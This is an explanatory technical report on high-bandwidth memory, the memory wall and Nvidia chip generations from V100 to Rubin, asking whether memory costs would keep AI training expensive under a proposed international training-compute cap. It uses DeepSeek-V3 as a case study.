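# High-bandwidth memory and the memory wall as limits on cheap AI training

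## What training needs from memory, and what a compute cap limits

AI developers train large models on specialized chips. Each chip has its own fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor, and it can compute only on data that this memory delivers. For decades, chip designers have increased the speed of arithmetic faster than the speed of memory. Some proposals for an international treaty on AI would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under such a treaty, if arithmetic kept getting cheaper, the largest legal training run would use the same number of operations, but each would cost less. A small firm or a university group might eventually be able to afford that run, unless memory kept it expensive.

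Memory could limit cheap AI training in several ways. It adds to the cost of every run, both through its own price and through the hours chips spend waiting for data. It also raises the amount of money a developer needs upfront, because a model too large for the available memory will not train at all. Even a newcomer with enough money may find no HBM for sale, since three companies make nearly all of the world's supply. A change that eases one of these problems may not ease the others.

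### What a cap counts

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that anyone may use to train one model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, has drafted one in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Because many stronger models already exist, the draft would also prohibit training them further (post-training) with more than 10^23 FLOP. The main limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when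 the draft was written. MIRI expected a run at the limit to cost around a million dollars.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather cap capability itself. But according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody can know what a model can do until it exists, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP beforehand. MIRI presents its numbers as a best guess and expects negotiators to revise them. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also starts the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP, but would regulate from 10^21 and expects the ceiling to come down as algorithms improve. That treaty would let states add other kinds of limits, such as on benchmark scores or parameter counts.

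Scher and colleagues count a training run's operations both as raw operations and as 16-bit equivalents, then apply the cap to the higher figure. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which chips perform faster, therefore makes a run cheaper but doesn't let the developer perform more operations under the cap.

The draft mentions memory mainly in its rule on clusters. Any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a data-center chip from 2022 with 80 GB of HBM) would have to be in a monitored facility. The memory limit is therefore 1,280 GB. Scher and colleagues added it to stop people from spreading an illegal run over many small clusters. Otherwise they treat HBM as secondary, writing that it and other chip metrics "matter less than the number of operations per second." How far that holds depends on how a training run uses its memory.

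### One step of training, and what the chips must keep

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) by assigning probabilities to the options. The loss measures how far off these predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, an optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

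Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because each layer needs one matrix product to compute the gradients of its own weights and another to compute the gradient it passes to the layer before it. Total training FLOP is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind derive this estimate in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of their 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. By this rule, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

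The chips must hold the model state from one training step to the next. This state consists of the weights, the gradients and the values the optimizer stores. Developers commonly train in mixed precision, using 16-bit (2-byte) numbers for the matrix products. The optimizer uses 32-bit numbers because many updates are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them. Adam, a widely used optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight.

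| What the chips keep | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| **Minimum** | **12** | **840 GB** |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| **With the second copy** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |

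The figure of 16 bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), and researchers still use it, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the second copy of the weights and gives a minimum of 12 bytes. Training therefore takes six to eight times as much memory as the 16-bit weights alone.

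At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of the 70-billion-parameter model fills the memory of fourteen H100s before the model processes any text. That is seven-eighths of the memory MIRI's draft allows an unmonitored cluster.

A cluster needs to hold this state only once. In the simplest way of dividing the work, every chip keeps a full copy of the model and handles its own share of the batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to split the state across the chips instead, so that a trillion-parameter model, with 16 TB of state, takes 16 GB on each of 1,024 chips. This increases traffic between the chips by about 50 percent. A thousand H100s have 80,000 GB of HBM in total, so 1,120 GB of state split this way would take up only 1.4 percent of it.

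Memory capacity becomes a constraint when each chip can do much more arithmetic. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. If a chip had a hundred times the H100's arithmetic speed and the same 80 GB of memory, ten of them would match the thousand for speed but hold only 800 GB, too little for the model state. The developer would have to buy at least four more chips for their memory or keep part of the state in cheaper storage than HBM. Capacity therefore sets a minimum number of chips for a run, which constrains developers who hope to use a few very fast chips but not those who already have a large cluster.

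### Activations, and paying for memory with arithmetic

The forward pass also produces intermediate results that the backward pass will need. These are the activations, and they grow with the amount of text in the batch. For a standard transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out the bytes per layer:

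activation memory = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences, h the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token) and a the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another. A model with roughly 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads. For a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, its activations take up 153 GB, nearly twice what an H100 holds.

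Developers reduce this memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them when the backward pass reaches their layer. In full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer and in effect run the forward pass twice. Arithmetic rises from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30 to 40 percent more running time. They reduced this overhead by recomputing only the part of the activations that comes from attention, the second term in the formula. That part makes up most of the memory in the example but takes little arithmetic to recompute. Recomputing it alone reduces the example's 153 GB to 46 GB. Combined with a way of splitting the remaining activations across chips, this method cut activation memory fivefold and removed over 90 percent of the added running time. For a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 Nvidia A100 chips, utilization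 (the share of peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves) rose from 42.1 to 54.2 percent.

Austin and colleagues calculate that even the leaner version stores 84 TB of activations for a somewhat smaller model and a batch of 4 million tokens. That would fill the HBM of about 1,050 H100s. To reduce this, developers can process the batch in smaller pieces, usually combined with some recomputation.

A developer short of memory can ordinarily make up for it by recomputing values instead of storing them, but under a compute cap the extra operations reduce how much data the developer can train on. Scher and colleagues count the operations that a run performs, which on a plain reading includes repeated ones. With full recomputation, the 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^24 FLOP after 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion, a reduction of a quarter.

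### How an HBM stack is built

HBM is made from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies (single pieces of finished silicon) and connects them vertically, using through-silicon vias, to a base die that handles traffic with the processor. The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) traces the design to work at the chip company AMD in the mid-2000s. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, and Nvidia announced a data-center chip with it in 2016.

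HBM is fast because it sits on an interposer with the processor. Ordinary server memory connects to the processor across a circuit board, through solder bumps about 730 micrometers apart, and a module of the current type, DDR5, has 288 pins. On an interposer the bumps can be 36 micrometers apart, which leaves room for 1,024 pins on one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, according to Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *The Future of Memory*. They put the stack's bandwidth at 1.2 TB per second, against 0.1 TB per second for memory on the board, and its energy per bit at about a fifth of the board memory's. In April 2025 JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, published the HBM4 standard, which doubles the width to 2,048 data lines. At up to 8 gigabits per second per line, an HBM4 stack delivers up to 2 TB per second, and with 16 dies it holds up to 64 GB. The die at the base of the stack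 is now made with a manufacturing process for logic chips, so it has room for circuits that used to sit on the processor, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).

Because HBM sits so close to the processor, its quantity is also fixed once the chip is finished. The package has space for a limited number of stacks, and nobody can add more later, as a server's owner can with DDR5. A developer who needs more HBM has to buy more chips, which also add computing power.

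### When memory sets the pace

How much bandwidth a chip needs depends on how much work it does with each byte. Arithmetic intensity measures this: it is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. In 2008 Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned the idea into a rule:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

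On a graph, the rule is a line that slopes upward and then goes flat. Programs on the slope are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic does not speed them up, while programs on the flat part are compute-bound. The line turns flat at a corner, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its corner is at about 295 FLOP per byte.

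For example, an H100 could multiply a square matrix of 16-bit weights, with 8,192 rows and columns, by either another matrix of the same size or a single vector.

| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.1 trillion | 134 million |
| Bytes moved | 403 million | 134 million |
| FLOP per byte | 2,731 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 1.1 milliseconds | 0.00014 milliseconds |
| Time to move the data | 0.12 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds |

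In the matrix product, each weight is used in 8,192 multiplications, and the arithmetic takes about nine times as long as the data transfer. With the vector, each weight is used in only one multiplication before the chip has to wait for the next weight, so the chip reaches a third of one percent of its peak speed. The figure of 2,731 is somewhat idealized, since the chip cannot keep whole matrices in its small on-chip memory and must load parts of them more than once. But the ninefold margin leaves time for these extra loads, and Austin and colleagues report that H100s usually reach 80 to 85 percent of peak.

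Real workloads fall between the two columns. A layer that processes a few hundred tokens at once multiplies its weights by a matrix with one column per token, and the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens. An H100 therefore becomes compute-bound at around 300 tokens per copy of the weights, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, uses far more tokens than that. A batch of 2 million tokens on 128 chips gives each chip about 16,000.

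A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before, so a chip that serves a single request spends its time on matrix-vector products, which have low arithmetic intensity. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 took far longer than BERT-Base on an Intel processor, although the two needed about the same number of FLOP. The models have similar designs, but GPT-2 writes token by token while BERT-Base reads its whole input at once. Serving hundreds of requests together raises the intensity. Text generation also matters for training, because in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text.

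The weight update is always memory-bound, because it reads and writes the whole model state and does little arithmetic on it, but it happens only once per training step. For the 70-billion-parameter model on a thousand H100s, with the state split among them, the update's memory traffic takes less than a millisecond. The matrix products for a batch of 4 million tokens take about 1.7 seconds, even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

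The roofline rule also applies to interconnect, using the link's bandwidth instead of the memory's. In an example from Austin and colleagues, one of Google's TPU v5e chips must do about 240 FLOP for each byte from its own HBM to stay busy, and nearly 4,400 for each byte it exchanges with a neighbor. Splitting a model across more chips to gain memory sends more of the data over these slower links.

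### The memory wall

Computer architects worried about all this long before AI chips existed. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, gave the problem its name and started from a simple equation for the average time of a memory access:

average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor, and p is the chance that it already holds the data. Wulf and McKee assumed a perfect cache, which misses only data the program has never touched before, and set those misses at 1 percent. They also assumed that DRAM started out four times slower than the cache, and that processors would improve by 80 percent a year and DRAM by 7 percent. Under these assumptions, the average access would take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Since about one instruction in five refers to memory, they put the wall at five cycles per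 access, beyond which a faster processor would not finish a program any sooner.

Wulf and McKee wrote that their forecast was "probably wrong too", since earlier predictions of this kind had all failed on some unstated assumption. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a later critique from TU Wien, identifies the fixed miss rate as the main error. That objection seems right for the matrix products of training, because a developer can increase the work done with each loaded byte by putting more tokens in the batch. For text generation at small batch sizes, the original argument still holds almost entirely, except that the limit is now bandwidth rather than the delay of a single access. Gholami and colleagues restate the argument in terms of bandwidth. They report that over 20 years, peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years.

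In the roofline model, the corner moves to the right when arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues give the early example of AMD's Opteron X4, which had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed of the X2 but the same memory bandwidth. The corner moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and programs with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the new chip.

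Training could become memory-bound too. The imaginary chip with a hundred times the H100's arithmetic and no more bandwidth would need about 29,500 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed, far more than the 2,731 of the large matrix product. That product, compute-bound today, would become memory-bound and run at about nine times the H100's peak speed instead of a hundred. Bigger batches would recover some of the loss, though beyond a certain size they slow down learning. More bandwidth would recover the rest, but memory has not become cheaper as arithmetic has. Dayo and colleagues find that the cost per byte of DRAM has been flat for over a decade. Whether real chips are heading toward this point depends on how much bandwidth and capacity their makers add along with the arithmetic.

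## Nvidia's chips from V100 to Rubin: arithmetic and memory compared

In Nvidia's specifications, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has kept rising only for low-precision arithmetic. At 16 bits, it is lower on the newest chip, Rubin, than on the H100 of 2022. Papers on AI hardware nonetheless usually assume that arithmetic speed is still growing faster than memory bandwidth. For example, *Co-Fabric* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for linking AI chips, says that chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data because of a "widening compute-to-bandwidth ratio".

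### What the well-known growth rates measure

The rates that Gholami and colleagues report amount to a 60,000-fold rise in arithmetic speed over 20 years, compared with 100-fold for DRAM bandwidth and 30-fold for interconnect bandwidth, which grew 1.4 times every two years. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research group Epoch AI, covers a shorter period and gives a smaller gap. Across 47 chips used for machine learning since 2010, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every 4 years, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth doubled in roughly five and a half years. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep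 growing.

None of these historical figures tracks, at a constant precision, the arithmetic that developers now use for training. Epoch AI's rate is for 32-bit operations, but large models train mostly on tensor cores, circuits built only to multiply matrices. Epoch AI had 16-bit tensor-core data for only eight chips and gave no growth rate for them. It did estimate that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores makes a chip about ten times faster. The 60,000-fold rise probably includes that switch too, since Gholami and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold gain to 16-bit arithmetic.

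The 64-bit series matters mainly for scientific simulation, and its trend has since reversed. Nvidia lists 33 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s for Rubin, no more than for the H100, while memory bandwidth has risen almost sixfold.

### Five generations of chips

The table below compares five generations of Nvidia's main training chip. The speeds are for dense matrices. Nvidia also advertises higher "sparse" speeds, which apply only when many of the numbers are zero. NVLink is Nvidia's own connection between chips in the same server or rack, and its bandwidth is the total for both directions.

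| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Lowest precision for training | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |
| Speed at that precision, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 1,979 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| HBM capacity, GB | 32 | 80 | 80 | 186 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 2.04 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
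| NVLink bandwidth, TB/s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The V100 and A100 columns describe the later versions of those chips, which had more memory than the first ones. The B200 and Rubin columns describe the versions Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

Dividing speed by bandwidth gives the corner of each chip's roofline, in FLOP per byte.

| FLOP per byte | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
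| HBM, 16-bit | 139 | 153 | 295 | 313 | 208 |
| HBM, lowest training precision | 139 | 153 | 591 | 1,250 | 1,823 |
| NVLink, 16-bit | 417 | 520 | 1,099 | 1,389 | 1,333 |

At 16 bits, the ratio of arithmetic to HBM bandwidth nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, hardly changed with the B200, and fell by a third with Rubin. Anyone extrapolating from the first change in 2022 would have expected the memory wall to arrive quickly. The B200 sold in eight-chip servers is a little slower at arithmetic than the rack version, and its ratio of about 280 is below the H100's.

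The ratio also depends on which memory Nvidia attaches to a given processor. The first A100 had slower memory than the one in the table and a ratio of 201 FLOP per byte. The H200, which is an H100 with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, has a ratio of 206. Over nine years the 16-bit ratio has fluctuated between about 140 and 310, and Rubin is near the middle of that range.

From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew 32-fold and bandwidth 21-fold, doubling about every 1.8 and 2.0 years respectively. Since the H100, bandwidth has grown faster, rising 5.7-fold while speed rose fourfold. These rates compare single flagship products and are cruder than Epoch AI's fitted trend. Part of the growth comes from packaging, because the B200 and Rubin each combine two large processor dies, while the H100 has one. Still, bandwidth on Nvidia's best chips has grown about twice as fast as the 2023 estimate for AI chips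 in general.

Rubin's lower ratio came from a change of plan. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth in 2025, then asked the memory makers for much faster HBM4 to catch up with a competing chip from AMD. At 13 TB/s, today's Rubin would need 308 FLOP per byte at 16 bits, about the same as the B200. In its June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia promised 22 TB/s. SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were struggling to reach this speed and expected early shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s.

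In October 2026 Nvidia lowered its figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s, and for NvLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that it did so by quietly editing the specification sheet. According to *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (TecStudio, 2026), Nvidia said the old numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. The largest cut was to the eight-chip server, from 176 to 130 TB/s. That leaves about 16 TB/s per chip and a ratio of 16-bit arithmetic to memory bandwidth of about 250, which is still below the H100's.

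### How precision changes the gap

The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth at the lowest training precision has risen at every step, 13-fold in all. Much of that increase comes from measuring bandwidth in bytes while the numbers have become smaller. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes and a 4-bit number takes up half a byte, so the same bandwidth delivers four times as many 4-bit numbers. If arithmetic also runs four times faster at 4 bits, the chip does as many operations per number delivered as before, and memory is no more of a bottleneck.

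Counting FLOP per number delivered removes this effect. At the lowest training precision of each chip, the figures are:

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per number | 278 | 306 | 591 | 625 | 911 |

The increase is now about threefold instead of 13-fold. (The 4-bit figures are slightly too low, because Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also stores a scaling factor for every small group of numbers.)

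On the H100 and B200, each halving of precision doubles the speed, so switching to smaller numbers leaves the balance between arithmetic and memory unchanged. On Rubin, however, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* attributes this to the tensor cores, which Nvidia made twice as wide for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Rubin is therefore only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, the B200's generation, at 16 bits. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported at the announcement that Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's. Rubin's memory bandwidth, after the October cut, is 2.4 times the B200's, so it has more bandwidth per operation than the B200 for 16-bit training but less for 4-bit training.

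A 4-bit training run also moves larger numbers. The optimizer still keeps its values in 32 bits, and the results of a matrix product usually go back to memory in 16. In the earlier example of two large square matrices, the arithmetic took an H100 about nine times as long as the data transfer. On Rubin, with 4-bit inputs and a 16-bit result, the arithmetic takes 31 microseconds and the data transfer 10, a ratio of about three, which repeated loads will reduce further.

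The number of tokens a chip needs per copy of the weights has also increased, from about 300 on the H100 to about 460 on Rubin at 4 bits. Pretraining batches supply far more than that, so pretraining should stay compute-bound on Rubin. Nvidia expects to need a quarter as many Rubins as B200s to train a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month. That fourfold reduction is closer to the gain in 4-bit arithmetic than to the gain in bandwidth, which is consistent with pretraining being compute-bound. However, this is a vendor's forecast, and it assumes software that makes good use of 4-bit numbers. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) guesses that most existing workloads will run only 1.5 to 2 times faster than on the previous rack, depending on whether computing or communication limits them.

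### Capacity and links

Memory capacity has grown more slowly than bandwidth. Rubin has nine times the V100's memory and 280 times its arithmetic speed at the lowest training precision. As a result, a developer under a compute cap has less and less spare memory in a cluster with enough arithmetic for the training run.

To finish 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, the developer would need 130 H100s, which have 10,400 GB of HBM in total. The 70-billion-parameter model's state, at 1,120 GB, would fill about a ninth of that. The same run would need only 15 Rubins, and the state would fill just over a quarter of their 4,320 GB. At 4 bits, eight Rubins would be fast enough, and the state would fill nearly half of their memory before the developer stored any activations. Memory capacity does not yet determine how many chips the run needs, but one or two more generations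 of chips with this balance of speed and memory would bring it close to doing so, at least for developers who are content to wait three months.

Bandwidth between chips has fallen further behind arithmetic than HBM bandwidth has. At 16 bits, the FLOP a chip must do for each byte sent over NVLink more than tripled from the V100 to Rubin, though it has leveled off since the B200. At the lowest training precision, it rose 28-fold, to about 11,700. Nvidia increased Rubin's NVLink bandwidth by doubling the links per chip from 18 to 36, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72*. Traffic that leaves the rack goes over an ordinary data-center network, where each chip gets 0.45 TB/s, about 15 percent of its NVLink bandwidth.

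Faster chips also reduce this problem for a run near the cap, though. The 130 H100s would occupy 17 eight-chip servers, which would have to exchange data over the slower network. Fifteen Rubins fit in one rack, so they can exchange all their data over NVLink.

### Where the bandwidth comes from

The bandwidth of an HBM stack is the number of data pins times the speed of each pin. Ma and Patterson list the maximum for each generation:

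| | HBM | HBM2 | HBM2E | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Data pins | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Gigabits per second per pin | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 8 |
| GB/s per stack | 128 | 307 | 461 | 819 | 1,254 | 2,048 |
| Most dies per stack | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Most GB per stack | 4 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 64 |
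| Nvidia chip (stacks) | | V100 (4) | A100 (5) | H100 (5) | Blackwell (8) | Rubin (8) |

The 21-fold rise in memory bandwidth from the V100 to Rubin comes from twice as many stacks, twice as many pins per stack, and pins that run about 5.3 times as fast. All three increases are getting harder to repeat.

HBM stacks have to sit along the edge of the processor, where its memory connections are. Arithmetic scales with a die's area, which grows faster than its edge as the die gets larger. Nvidia went from five stacks to eight by joining two dies, but that left four stacks per die, compared with five on the H100's single die. Rubin keeps the layout of two dies and eight stacks.

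The memory makers had trouble with pin speed. To reach 22 TB/s with eight stacks, each pin would have had to carry 10.7 gigabits per second, compared with 8 in the HBM4 standard. The final 19.2 TB/s requires about 9.4. In the eight-chip server, each chip gets 16 TB/s, so the pins run at almost exactly the standard speed. Faster memory also uses more power. Ma and Patterson's rough figure for HBM4 is 41 GB/s per watt, so 19.2 TB/s would take around 470 watts, about a quarter of the 1,800 watts that Nvidia assumes for each Rubin in one of its four-chip systems.

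Taller stacks add capacity but not bandwidth, since the pins are at the bottom. They are also harder to manufacture and package. The dies themselves are improving slowly. DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain, starting from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten. Ma and Patterson find that HBM's price per GB and its price per GB/s both rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while standard DDR4 server memory became much cheaper. Nvidia has kept bandwidth growing alongside 16-bit arithmetic by putting more memory, and more expensive memory, on each chip. The memory wall can therefore stay in the same place in the roofline model while memory makes up more of the chip's price.

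Other designs avoid some of these limits. Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept all their data in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, but language models became too large for it and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Stacking memory on top of the logic would replace the connections at the edge with vertical ones across the whole surface. Such a stack is hard to cool. One remedy is to slow down the arithmetic, which suits text generation much better than pretraining. High-bandwidth flash, a stack of flash-memory dies, would hold about ten times as much as HBM, but flash wears out with repeated writing, and training changes the weights at every step. Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash for weights that stay fixed while a model serves users.

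### One chip and the world's total

The combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips is growing much faster than the bandwidth of a single chip. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1-fold a year. The bandwidth of Nvidia's best chip grew about 1.5-fold a year from the H100 to Rubin, so most of the growth in the total must come from the number of chips. Epoch AI tracks the total as a rough measure of how much AI use the world's chips can serve. The total doesn't determine whether a given chip has to wait for its memory, because a second chip doubles the arithmetic along with the bandwidth. A capped run would be small compared with all the chips shipped, since the thousand H100s in the earlier example have roughly 1/20,000 of their bandwidth.

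## DeepSeek-V3: the memory needs of a pretraining run near the proposed cap

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about three times as many operations as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, so it roughly shows how much memory a run near the cap needs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and published a detailed account. About 110 of those chips could have held the model state. DeepSeek needed the rest for their computing power, and its engineers put much of their effort into coping with slow connections between chips.

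### A mixture-of-experts model

An ordinary ("dense") transformer uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each layer after the first three has 256 routed experts. The router sends each token to eight of these, and one more expert processes every token. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

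Arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but memory depends on all of them, because every expert has its own weights, gradients and optimizer values. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need roughly as many FLOP per token but an eighteenth of the memory.

A cap on FLOP would probably push developers toward such sparse models. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training the model takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer with a fixed number of FLOP can therefore train a sparse model on far more text than a dense one of similar size. If memory limits capped training at all, it should do so first in models like DeepSeek-V3.

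### Operations and chip-hours

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, with active parameters in place of total parameters, pretraining took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out the arithmetic attention uses to compare tokens with one another. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion FLOP per token gives a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

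DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the larger FLOP total by the chip-hours gives 386 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, close to the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured during training. This is 39 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. However, DeepSeek ran most of its matrix products in 8 bits, where the H800's peak is twice as high, so each chip ran at only about 20 percent of its 8-bit peak.

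### The model state and the fewest chips that could hold it

DeepSeek's mix of precisions differed from the common one. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek kept the gradients and a master copy of the weights in 32 bits but stored each of Adam's two averages in 16 bits, and found no visible harm from doing so.

| What the chips keep | Bytes per parameter | For 671 billion parameters |
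|---|---|---|
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Adam's two averages, 16-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Working copy of the weights, 8-bit | 1 | 0.7 TB |
| **Total** | **13** | **8.7 TB** |

The last line assumes that the chips store the working copy in the same format they use to multiply it. Keeping it in 16 bits would add 0.7 TB. At the more common 16 bytes per parameter, the state would take up 10.7 TB.

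An H800 has 80 GB of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the 2,048 chips had 164 TB in total. The model state would fill 5.3 percent of that. Holding it would take at least 110 H800s, 47 B200s or 31 Rubins.

A real run would also need room for activations. With full recomputation, the stored layer inputs take up 3.6 GB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. If each of 110 chips worked on one sequence, these inputs would fill about five more H800s, and the layer being recomputed would need some space too. About 120 chips should therefore be enough. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) examines how the memory per chip changes with the size of each piece of the batch, the amount of recomputation and how the state is split, but for its own configurations rather than DeepSeek's.

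At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 110 H800s would take 2.8 years to finish the run. Finishing in three months would take about 1,230, eleven times the number that the model state requires. A developer who stopped at 10^24 FLOP could train the same model on 4.5 trillion tokens, but doing so in three months would still take about 375 H800s, more than three times the minimum for memory.

The state is also nearly seven times the 1,280 GB of memory that the draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. The limit would therefore keep a model like this out of such clusters unless the developer stored most of the state outside HBM.

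### How DeepSeek coped with slow connections

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. It has the same 16-bit speed, but Nvidia cut its NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s. That is 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Each chip also had a 50 GB/s network adapter for traffic between DeepSeek's eight-chip servers.

Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on these connections. In every layer with experts, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and its engineers found that communication then took about as long as the arithmetic. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that communication can take up to 60 percent of training time for models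 of this type if the developer does nothing to reduce it.

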